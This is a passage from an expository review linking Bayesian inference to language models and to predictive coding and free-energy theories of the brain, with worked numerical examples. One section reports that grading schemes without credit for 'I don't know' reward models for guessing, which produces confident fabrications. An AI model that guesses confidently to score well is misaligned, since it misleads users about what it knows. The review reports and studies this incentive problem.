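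Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.75, and a model forecasts 0.7 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.8 in the other. Each forecast has an expected loss about 0.01 bits higher than the Bayesian one, but their average, 0.75, has no excess loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss from using one order is always the sum of the averaged forecast's excess loss and the reduction in loss that averaging over orders would give.

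They measured the excess in two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 coin tosses, the forecasts cost 0.020 and 0.011 bits more than the Bayesian ones, and with four possible symbols the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (Before scoring, they mixed in a uniform forecast with a weight of 1%, so that no probability could be zero.)

After 256 observations, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same forecast, so small samples are more informative. With four symbols and four observations, the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over orderings of the observations, differed from the Bayesian forecasts by 0.116 bits. They were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed frequencies. A rule that adds one to every count fitted about as well as the Bayesian reference, as expected, since that rule is itself Bayesian with a uniform prior. On a harder task,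 continuing a list of numbers that depend on two others, the smaller model's excess loss was still 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to *position encoding*, the signal that marks each token's place in a transformer's input. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they restarted the position count at each example, so every example started at the same position. The variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21, but the log loss rose slightly, by 0.020 nats. In a task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, because the model needed the position signal to do that task well.

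They also trained small transformers from scratch. Order had some effect with each of four common position encodings, but none beyond rounding error without position encoding. This shows that position encoding is enough to cause order effects, though the comparison is less informative than it looks because they had designed the network without encoding to ignore order.

The effect of averaging over orders varied across ordinary benchmarks. Averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the loss on a broad set of exam questions by only 0.0023 nats. When the prompt contained passages of evidence for answering a question, averaging over their order reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token in Qwen and 0.0098 in Llama. These benchmarks have no known Bayesian answer, so the reductions measure how sensitive the models are to order, not how far their predictions are from Bayesian ones.

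The reply supports the claim that forecasts in simple tasks can score nearly as well as a Bayesian's. This is weaker than the claim Falck and colleagues rejected, so both sets of results can be true. An excess of 0.02 bits is hard to notice on one toss, but if it persisted for 100 tosses it would add up to 2 bits, enough for a modest number of generated sequences to reveal the difference. Someone who wants only the next forecast may reasonably ignore the excess, but the drug company could not, because it would be relying on 50 generated patients in a row. Chlon and colleagues also tested newer models than Falck and colleagues did, on mostly different tasks, so they did not show that the original failures had little effect on forecast scores.

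### Calibration before and after later training

Calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, is a looser requirement. A Bayesian predictor is calibrated over cases drawn from its own prior. On a multiple-choice question, a language model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer's token, such as "A" or "B". Confidence is harder to measure on an open question, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

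Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. *Base models*, which have had only next-token training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they answered fewer questions correctly.

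Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in an answer. Shifting probability away from every wording of that answer, until the confidence is 60%, would reduce log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. But to make it, the network must adjust its probabilities for the first word of the answer, so before it starts writing it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give.

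The theory predicts poorer calibration when a model reasons at length, because the model often can't anticipate its answer. Base models did become poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up a modest share of the 50 answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the distribution was easier to predict, as the theory requires. The theory explains calibration as the absence of one kind of correctable error, which does not require the network to weigh hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

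Later training often removes this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one fine-tuned in the same way and then trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which raises the probability of answers people prefer relative to those they reject. The first two were better calibrated than the third. Only preference optimisation departs from log loss, so the change of objective seems to matter more than the switch to answering questions.

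Suppose that, given everything in the training text, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training instead awards a point for each right answer, a model that samples in those proportions scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while one that always gives the first answer scores 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards one. The model still outputs a probability distribution over tokens, but that distribution is now a way of choosing what to write rather than a forecast of what a human text would contain. Developers often penalise large departures from the base model, which slows this change but does not restore the original objective.

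Language models may retain information about their uncertainty after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that models trained this way looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing all their raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely corrected this on several tasks. With two possible answers, this adjustment turns a confidence of 90% into about 71%. The paper also says that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no such adjustment could fix.

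Papers from 2026 still describe this problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and human feedback damage calibration even when they improve accuracy. It also cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) criticizes rewards that depend only on correctness on similar grounds. It proposes also rewarding correct answers that agree with the model's other attempts and incorrect answers that disagree with them. Both papers base the general claim on earlier measurements, so they don't establish how well calibrated the leading commercial models of 2026 are.

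### Why good forecasts can produce false statements

A perfect Bayesian predictor would produce some of the falsehoods usually called *hallucinations*, so such errors are not evidence that a language model fails to predict like a Bayesian. Suppose the training text never mentions a particular person's birthday. The best forecast then gives each date a probability of about 1/365. A program that samples from this forecast to complete the sentence "Her birthday is" will print a specific date that is almost certainly wrong.

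*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) turned this observation into a lower bound on the rate of false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The bound depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data.

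Facts that occur once matter because their share of the training data indicates how often new text will involve facts missing from that data. For example, if 20 million of 100 million training statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about that person. The remaining data would then not contain that birthday. So roughly 20% of new birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays are missing from the full data. A model that states birthdays as often as the text does will have to guess in those cases. Its errors will be about the missing birthdays, while its weights may correctly store the ones that appeared once.

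In the theorem, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus three corrections. The first is about half a percentage point when there are 365 possible dates. The second shrinks with more data. It is about 1.5 points for 100 million examples, which leaves a lower bound of 18%, but nearly 12 points for a million, which leaves less than 8%. The third measures miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues show that it should be small after next-token training because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss, which is much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give.

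The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. This assumption suits birthdays better than capital cities, which a model may be able to infer from other text. The proof also assumes that the questions come from the same distribution in training and in use, and that the training statements are all true. Kalai and colleagues expect false training data to increase the error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treats the singleton rate and miscalibration as the two practical influences on the error rate, since researchers can measure both and change them through the training data.

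Kalai and colleagues also have a more general result that covers other kinds of errors. They use the model to classify statements from an equal mix of true ones and random false ones, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of generating false statements is at least twice the error rate of this classification, apart from small corrections. Poor models can make such errors even when the data contain a clear pattern, as when a model miscounts the letters in a word.

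A finished product could still avoid hallucination by answering from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know", though its output would no longer match the text distribution. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination partly to how developers grade their models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a 90% threshold, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

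This is a good account of why developers' incentives favour guessing. But the bound applies to base models and doesn't predict how often a tuned chatbot will make things up.

### Learning about a user over several rounds

A model can be well calibrated on average even if it hardly responds to new evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested updating directly in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a task whose exact Bayesian solution they could calculate. A simulated traveller chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends a flight and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The traveller has one of 624 equally likely sets of preferences.

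Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian program was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model when they ran the tests, went from 45% to 51%, and human participants went from 39% to 47%. Several smaller models stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Base models did no better, so training after pretraining cannot fully explain the models' weak results.

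When Qiu and colleagues used the choices of 500 real people, the original models started well but didn't improve from round to round. Their good start fits the argument that a model trained on human text should have a different prior, because real travellers usually prefer cheap flights. That argument doesn't excuse the models' failure to update their prior.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three models. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. The other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds.

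| Accuracy after one round → after five | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian program's educated guesses than from the correct answers. With unlimited data, minimising log loss on the correct answers would be enough to produce the Bayesian forecast, but Qiu and colleagues used only ten conversations for each possible traveller. After one round, two travellers with different tastes may have made the same choice and yet want different flights next, so the correct answers conflict. The Bayesian program gives the same recommendation whenever the evidence is the same, which probably makes its strategy easier to learn from a limited number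 of examples.

The training carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, the Gemma model trained on Bayesian flight recommendations scored 66%, compared with 53% for the version trained on correct answers and 37% for the original. In a shopping task with real products, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. The models had therefore learned more than rules about flights, although every task still involved inferring one person's tastes from repeated choices. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the method by also training a model to write out the Bayesian teacher's beliefs. In its film task, the model writes its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for each film before recommending one.

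Matching the Bayesian program's recommendations does not show that a model has acquired anything like a posterior. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the fine-tuned Gemma models. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations matched the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. When the Bayesian-trained version differed from the program, it usually recommended the program's second choice.

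Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple readouts to recover the program's probabilities for the traveller's preferences from the network's internal activity. This worked from the middle layers onwards in both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the one with the Bayesian teacher, and not at all in the original. When they altered the activity to insert a particular belief about the traveller, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations shifted somewhat. Transferring its beliefs into the other fine-tuned model improved that model's recommendations, but not to the same level. Training on Bayesian recommendations therefore seems to have improved both the beliefs and how the network uses them. But the match is incomplete, because the readout was not most accurate in the conversations where the model's choices were closest to the Bayesian program's.

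## Predictive coding and free energy as inference

Tsvilodub and colleagues had to train readouts to find anything like a posterior inside a fine-tuned language model. Neuroscientists who favour predictive coding instead start from Bayesian inference, derive a circuit in which some units hold the current estimate and others hold the errors, and then ask whether the cortex contains a circuit like this.

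### From Helmholtz to Friston

The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, recount one of his arguments. The world seems to stay still when people move their eyes, even though the image sweeps across the retina, but it seems to move when they press on an eyeball with a finger. Helmholtz concluded that the brain uses a record of its commands to the eye muscles to predict and cancel the image motion that those commands cause. A finger moves the eye without a command, so nothing cancels the motion.

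Engineers use prediction to save bandwidth, for example by transmitting only the difference between each video frame and the one before. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that neurons should also avoid sending redundant signals, because they use a lot of energy. "Predictive coding" originally meant this kind of efficient coding, according to *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021). In 1982 Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs applied it to the retina, where a cell can subtract the brightness predicted from neighbouring points and pass on only the remainder. Ten years later David Mumford extended the idea to the whole cortex. He suggested that higher areas send templates down and lower areas send back whatever the templates don't match, but he ran no simulations.

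In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a small hierarchical network on patches of natural photographs to explain *end-stopped* neurons in the visual cortex. These neurons respond strongly to a short bar but weakly or not at all to one that extends beyond the small part of the visual field they cover. A simple feature detector should not be affected by anything outside the part it covers. In photographs, however, a short piece of line usually belongs to a longer one, so the network's higher level came to predict long bars well and isolated short ones badly. The units that signalled its errors therefore responded more to short bars. Of 32 such units, 28 were end-stopped, and only five still were when Rao and Ballard cut the feedback from the higher level. The simulation showed that prediction errors could produce end-stopping, though Rao and Ballard accepted that connections within a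 single cortical area might also produce some effects of this kind.

In *A theory of cortical responses* (2005), Friston restated Helmholtz's ideas in terms of modern statistics and identified variational free energy as the quantity that Rao and Ballard's network minimises. From 2006 he and his colleagues extended the account to action and to self-organising systems in general, and in a 2010 review he presented the result as a possible unified theory of the brain. The original model did not strictly need the free-energy framework, as *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) points out. Rao and Ballard had derived their equations by maximising a posterior probability.

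### Four terms that writers often mix up

| Term | Main claim | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | The brain works by predicting its inputs and correcting its model from the errors | Through more specific models |
| Predictive coding | Predictions pass down a hierarchy and errors pass up, with separate units for estimates and errors | Record from the units, or block the feedback |
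| Free-energy principle | Any system that maintains itself can be described as keeping variational free energy low | Not directly, according to its defenders |
| Active inference | Agents also act to bring their inputs into line with their priors | Specify an agent's model and compare it with behaviour or recordings |

*Learned uncertainty* treats predictive processing as an application of the free-energy principle to the brain. One can also accept either without the other. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that the principle and Helmholtz's account of perception are conceptually independent, because one can apply the principle to an organism's dynamic coupling with its environment without supposing that the organism tests hypotheses. A neuroscientist could also find Rao and Ballard's error units in the cortex and still reject Friston's claims about living things in general.

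### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Let u be an observation and v its hidden cause. A model of the world consists of a prior p(v) and a rule p(u | v) for how causes produce observations. The *surprise* of the observation is −ln p(u), which is log loss, measured here in nats. Calculating it requires adding up p(v) p(u | v) over every possible cause. For the listener who heard "wee", the sum had two terms, 0.15 and 0.075, one for each town. With 100 features that may each be present or absent, it has about 10³⁰ terms. With continuous causes, the sum becomes an integral, which often has no formula. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, doubts that a simple biological circuit could evaluate such an integral.

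*Variational inference* replaces this sum with a search. One picks a manageable family of distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member q(v) that comes closest to the posterior. The free energy of a guess q is

F = E[ln q(v) − ln p(u, v)]

where E averages over q. Everything in this formula is available, because p(u, v) is just p(v) p(u | v). Since p(u, v) also equals p(v | u) p(u), one can rewrite it as

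F = −ln p(u) + KL(q(v) ‖ p(v | u))

The KL divergence is never negative, as the optimality proof showed, so free energy is always at least as large as the surprise. The two are equal only when q is the exact posterior. Changing q has no effect on p(u), so any change that lowers the free energy must bring the guess closer to the posterior. (Bogacz uses F for the negative of this quantity and therefore maximises it.)

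A third way of writing the same quantity separates two costs:

F = KL(q(v) ‖ p(v)) − E[ln p(u | v)]

The first term, *complexity*, measures how far the guess has moved from the prior. The second measures how badly the guess accounts for the observation.

A language model's training loss is also the negative log-probability of its input, but the model computes it exactly because it assigns probabilities to tokens directly, without summing over hidden causes. This loss is exact for the model's own probabilities, which may still be poor forecasts. Even if the network infers a topic or a speaker internally, its loss includes no separate guess q and no gap between a bound and the surprise.

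Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, call next-token training a form of predictive coding. This is a reasonable description of the objective, but "prediction" has two meanings here. In the 1999 simulations, the higher level predicted the lower level's response to a still image the network was already receiving, whereas a language model predicts a token it has not yet received.

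Later versions of predictive coding handle changing inputs. Friston's version estimates velocity, acceleration and further rates of change as well as position. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* also cites networks trained to predict future inputs, which reproduce other properties of the cortex. These networks are closer to next-token training than the original model was.

### A fish judging its depth

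Suppose a fish estimates its depth from water pressure. It is usually about 3 metres down, and its prior is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 1. Its pressure sense now gives a reading of 5, with a noise variance of 4. (The figures are invented.)

For bell curves, *precisions*, which are the reciprocals of variances, simply add. The prior has precision 1 and the reading has precision 1/4, so the posterior has precision 1.25 and variance 0.8. Its mean is the average of 3 and 5 weighted by precision:

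(1 × 3 + 0.25 × 5) / 1.25 = 3.4

In this case, the surprise can be calculated with a formula. Before the reading, the fish's model predicts readings with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the surprise of a reading of 5 is ½ ln(2π × 5) + 2²/(2 × 5) ≈ 2.124 nats. The table compares this surprise with the free energy of three guesses.

| Guess about depth | Complexity | Cost of misfit | Free energy (nats) |
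|---|---|---|---|
| The prior: mean 3, variance 1 | 0 | 2.237 | 2.237 |
| Trust the reading: mean 5, variance 1 | 2 | 1.737 | 3.737 |
| The posterior: mean 3.4, variance 0.8 | 0.092 | 2.032 | 2.124 |

The guess centred on 5 fits the reading best but has the highest free energy, because it is so far from the prior. Moving from the prior to the posterior lowers free energy from 2.237 to 2.124, which equals the surprise and is the lowest value any guess can reach.

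The absolute values mean little, since measuring depth in centimetres would add ln 100 to every free energy in the table. If the prior and the sense were both very precise, the surprise could be negative, because a probability density can exceed one. Millidge and colleagues justify a related bound by saying that ln p(u) cannot be positive, which is true of a token's probability but not of a density. The derivation above does not depend on the sign of ln p(u), because it requires only that the KL divergence be non-negative.

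### Precision weighting

The fish's estimate can also be written as the old estimate plus a fraction of the prediction error:

3 + (5 − 3) × 1/(1 + 4) = 3.4

The fraction is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances. If the pressure sense were better, with a noise variance of 1, the fraction would be 1/2 and the estimate would be 4 metres. The error is 2 metres in both cases, but the fish should correct its estimate by more when the reading is more reliable, which is called *precision weighting*. Similarly, the Bayesian rule for the coin corrected the estimate by a smaller fraction of the error as the evidence behind the estimate grew.

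Rao and Ballard's equations divided each error by a noise variance, which weights it by precision (the inverse of variance), although Millidge and colleagues say that precision was absent from the model. Rao and Ballard set the variances by hand, whereas Friston's version can learn them. Bogacz describes a rule under which a synapse that stores the variance grows stronger when squared errors are larger than expected and weaker when they are smaller. On average, the stored value settles at the true variance. In his simulation of 1,000 trials, it came close to the true value of 2.

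Friston and others have also used precision to explain attention. On this view, attending to something raises the precision of errors about it, giving them more influence on the estimate. Models built this way reproduce the main results of the Posner task, in which a cue directs people's attention to where a target may appear. Other researchers have attributed autism and schizophrenia to badly set precisions.

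Millidge and colleagues question the link between precision and attention. A strobe light and a large block of bright, constant colour both attract attention, but precision is the inverse of variance, so it would be low for the strobe light and high for the block of colour. Attention can also shift very quickly, while precision in the equations is a parameter that changes slowly, like the strength of a synapse. One possible solution is to add a system that predicts precision from context, but most of its mathematics has not been worked out. The basic derivation therefore supports weighting errors by reliability, but it does not provide a theory of attention.

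### How the circuit settles

In the circuit that Bogacz describes, a *value unit* holds the current estimate φ as its level of activity. One *error unit* compares the estimate with the reading, and another compares it with the prior. The strengths of connections store the prior mean and the variances, because these have to last, while activity can change from moment to moment. For the fish, the estimate changes at the rate

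(5 − φ)/4 − (φ − 3)/1

The first term pulls the estimate towards the reading and the second pulls it towards the prior. The error units can do the division by inhibiting themselves. The unit for the reading does this through a connection of strength 4. When the difference between reading and estimate is 2, its activity settles at 0.5, where an inhibition of 4 × 0.5 cancels the input.

If the estimate starts at 3 and moves in time steps of 0.4, it halves its distance from 3.4 at every step.

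| Step | Estimate φ | Error from the reading | Error from the prior | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.425 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3.35 | 0.4125 | 0.35 | 0.0625 |
| Settled | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the circuit settles, the errors balance but do not vanish, so the fish's best estimate still differs from both what it expected and what it senses. The transformer that Kang and colleagues constructed for regression works in much the same way, except that the process runs across successive attention layers instead of over time.

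A hierarchy repeats this arrangement. Suppose the fish swims deeper by day, and a higher level of its brain estimates the time of day. The prior mean is then no longer fixed, because the higher level's value units send it down as a prediction. The lower level sends back the error between its own estimate and that prediction. If the fish keeps finding itself deeper than predicted, these errors push the higher level towards "day", which in turn raises the predicted depth. Each value unit settles on a compromise between the errors at its own level and those from the level below. In the pure form of the theory, as Millidge and colleagues stress, only errors travel upwards, and the raw reading never reaches the higher level. (The same errors also drive slower changes in the connections, which is how the circuit learns.)

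In 2012 Bastos and colleagues matched this scheme to the layers of the cortex. They placed the error units in the upper layers, which send most of the connections to higher areas, and the predictions in the deep layers, which send connections back to lower areas.

The circuit is most useful when exact inference is hard. In Bogacz's example, an animal judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects, which increases with the square of the size. The prior mean is 3, the light reading is 2, and both variances are 1. The posterior is no longer a bell curve, and calculating all of it requires the difficult integral. But the only change the circuit needs is to multiply the error from the light by how steeply the light increases with size. The circuit then soon settles at about 1.6, the peak of the exact posterior. This estimate is far below 3 because food of that size would reflect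 light of about 9.

### What a single estimate leaves out

The value unit holds one number, so the circuit's guess q puts all its probability on a single point. If the hidden quantity is continuous, the free energy is then strictly infinite, but Bogacz drops the infinite term as a constant because it does not depend on where the point lies. The remaining term, −ln p(u, φ), is lowest at the peak of the posterior. The circuit therefore performs maximum a posteriori estimation, and Rao and colleagues say the same of traditional predictive coding. Many derivations assume a bell-shaped q instead, but according to Millidge and colleagues they give the same updates for the mean, and the variance again drops out.

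For the fish, the peak and the mean of the posterior are both 3.4, so the estimate is correct. No unit in this circuit calculates the posterior variance of 0.8, although one could calculate it from the two variances stored in the connections.

The omission matters when evidence arrives over time. Suppose the fish stays where it is and gets a second reading of 5. Its prior should now be the old posterior, with mean 3.4 and variance 0.8. It should therefore correct its estimate by 1/6 of the new error, then 1/7 of the next, and so on. A circuit that carried forward the estimate of 3.4 but kept the original variance of 1 would use 1/5 every time and give recent readings too much weight, just as gradient descent with a constant learning rate did in the coin example. This error arises only when the readings come one after another. If both arrived together through separate error units, the circuit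 would reach the correct estimate of 3.67, because it would not need to update the variance between readings.

Point estimates do worse when there are separate possibilities, as with the listener who became overconfident by settling on Glasgow after one "wee". Bogacz thinks it reasonable to assume that the brain often represents only the most likely interpretation. He cites binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different image in each eye see only one at a time. Conscious perception may work this way, but that would not make the brain a Bayesian predictor in the sense used for language models. The free-energy framework also allows guesses with a variance or several peaks, but these need more elaborate circuits than the one described here.

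### Acting to reduce surprise

The fish can lower its free energy to the surprise of 2.124 nats by changing its estimate, but no further while the reading is still 5. If it swims upwards until its pressure sense reads 3, the surprise falls to 1.724 nats, the lowest value possible with this prior and this sense. In *active inference*, an extension of the free-energy account, an agent also reduces its expected error by acting.

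This only works if the fish keeps its prior. An ordinary Bayesian agent that kept finding itself at 5 metres would come to expect 5 metres and have no reason to move. Active inference therefore represents what an agent needs as priors that evidence does not change. Millidge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built in a very high precision for signals such as hunger and pain, so that an animal cannot learn to ignore them.

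Fixed priors also address a common objection, that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. An animal whose model predicts that it is usually well fed would find the room increasingly surprising as it grew hungry. But such a prior is no longer a belief in the ordinary sense, because one distribution cannot represent both what an agent expects and what it wants. A climber lost in the snow, for example, expects to be cold but wants to be warm. Models that include planning therefore represent preferred observations separately from beliefs about the present, and score each course of action by its expected free energy.

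Friston and colleagues (2017) derived the activity of neurons from a model of decision-making of this type. They report that it reproduces many known effects, including weaker responses to repeated stimuli and shifts in dopamine responses. Reproducing known effects is a weaker test than predicting new ones, but the model is at least specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. Rao and colleagues list the close integration of action with prediction as one of the main things current language models lack.

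### Can the free-energy principle be wrong?

The freedom to choose priors can make these models hard to refute. If the fish behaves as though its depth were 3.2 metres, a modeller can say that it assumes a noise variance of 9. If it behaves as though the depth were 4 metres, the modeller can say that the variance is 1. Any estimate between 3 and 5 metres fits some variance. If the fish dives instead of rising, the modeller can say that it prefers deep water. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes this objection to the free-energy principle as a whole. It argues that the more universal a theory is claimed to be, the harder its assumptions are to see, and that supporters can present a lack of possible counterexamples as a strength.

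In reply, *On Bayesian mechanics* argues that evidence cannot directly confirm or refute the free energy principle. The paper acknowledges that early publications suggested otherwise by calling it a theory, and notes that later work treats it more as a modelling framework or heuristic. Physicists use the principle of stationary action in a similar way. They choose a function that describes a particular system, derive equations of motion from the principle, and test their choice of function by experiment. Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *The Free Energy Principle*, accepts some of the criticism of the free energy principle's explanatory power but defends its potential as a grand unifying theory.

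The reply is fair, but if no observation can count against the principle, none can support it either. The principle alone gives no reason to expect error units in the cortex or to think that brains learn as language models do. Those claims need evidence about particular models. Observations could refute a model that fixes the fish's prior variance at 1 and its noise variance at 4, because it predicts that the fish corrects its estimate by a fifth of every error. Under this model, a reading of 8 must produce an estimate of 4, a reading of 13 must produce 5, and making the pressure sense less reliable must shrink the correction by a calculable amount.

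## How cortex could learn from prediction errors, and what recordings show

The fish's circuit corrected its estimate of depth without changing its connections, but a brain that learns by prediction must also change them. In predictive coding, once activity has settled, each synapse changes in proportion to the error at one end multiplied by the activity at the other. This rule is *local* because both quantities are available at the synapse.

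*Backpropagation*, the method that computes the gradients for language models, is not local. It runs the network forwards, measures the error at the output, and then sends that error backwards in a separate phase, multiplying it by the strength of each connection it passes. This gives the exact effect of every weight on the final loss. But *Efficient Online Learning with Predictive Coding Networks* (2025) points out that each unit needs information that depends on the whole pathway from output to input. It is hard to see how a cortical synapse could get this information. If the local rule produced the same weight changes without it, brains and language models could share a learning algorithm as well as an objective.

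### A chain of three units

Suppose an input unit drives a hidden unit through a weight a, and the hidden unit drives an output unit through a weight b. The input is 1, a is 0.5 and b is 2, so the hidden activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. The correct output is 2, so the error is 1.

For b, backpropagation multiplies the output error by the hidden activity, giving a change of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For a, it multiplies the output error by b and by the input, giving 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. (The learning rate then scales both.)

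Predictive coding instead fixes the output unit at 2 and lets the hidden activity h move until it minimises

½(h − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2h)²

The first bracket is the hidden unit's error, the difference between its activity and the value predicted from the input. The second is the output unit's error. The sum is lowest at h = 0.9, where the errors are 0.4 and 0.2. The local rule then changes a by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and b by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

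These changes are smaller than backpropagation's, and their ratio is about 2.2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so no learning rate would make the two methods agree. The methods differ because the hidden unit absorbs most of the error before any weight changes. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) gives a formula for networks without nonlinearities. With one hidden layer, predictive coding in effect minimises the ordinary squared-error loss divided by one plus the sum of the squared output weights. The divisor here is 1 + 2² = 5. A larger b increases the divisor, which lowers the minimised quantity even if the output doesn't improve.

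James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that predictive coding can nevertheless approximate backpropagation. One way is to pull the output only weakly towards its target. If the second squared error has a hundredth of its previous weight, the hidden activity moves only from 0.5 to 0.519. Multiplying the changes by 100 gives 1.92 for a and 0.499 for b, and the match with backpropagation becomes exact as the pull approaches zero.

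Later proofs showed an exact match without requiring the pull to shrink toward zero. In one, every prediction stays fixed at its value from the first forward pass. In the chain, the output error then stays at 1, the hidden error settles at 2, and the weight changes are 2 and 0.5. In another, from 2020, each weight changes at the exact step when the error first reaches it, which would require some kind of clock.

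| Method | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predictive coding, output fixed at the target | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Predictive coding, weak pull (rescaled) | 1.92 | 0.499 |
| Predictive coding, frozen predictions | 2 | 0.5 |

Each of these routes has a drawback. Noisy neurons might not register a change from 0.5 to 0.519. Freezing the predictions makes the circuit match backpropagation exactly, but Potter and Rhodes (2026), in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, point out that the settling process then no longer reduces the free energy, and that the settled activity no longer approximates the posterior. This second drawback matters more for the comparison with Bayes because it removes the circuit's connection with Bayesian inference.

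Innocenti and Bogacz's group found a way to bring learning closer to backpropagation without changing the settling process. Suppose 1,000 hidden units, each with an output weight of about 1, feed an output that averages them. Each then has an effective weight of 1/1,000, so the divisor is about 1.001 instead of 5. If the weights and learning rates are scaled suitably, the relative difference from backpropagation shrinks in proportion to the network's depth divided by its width. Innocenti and colleagues proved this for linear networks, and found nearly identical update directions in nonlinear ones when the activity had settled. They suggest that the brain is wide enough relative to its depth to benefit, since each neuron has 5,000 to 10,000 synapses and cortex has six layers. But those six layers are all within one patch of cortex, and a visual signal passes through several areas and loops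 back, so the relevant depth is much less certain.

The feedback connection still has to be as strong as the forward one, because the output error has to reach the hidden unit multiplied by b, the forward connection's strength. Changing both connections by the same product of error and activity could keep them equal, but only if they started out equal or something made them converge.

### Settling before learning

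Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that departing from backpropagation is an advantage, though most of this work treats it as a defect. In the process they named *prospective configuration*, the activity first moves towards the pattern the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change so that the network produces this pattern by itself. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. If it smells the salmon but hears nothing because of an injured ear, it should stop expecting the sound and go on expecting the smell.

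For example, suppose the sight of the river drives one hidden unit, which drives a sound unit and a smell unit. All three weights are 1, so the bear expects both the sound and the smell at a strength of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation reduces the weight from sight and the weight to sound to 0.9 each. The expected sound falls to 0.81, but the expected smell also falls, to 0.9, because it depends on the same hidden unit.

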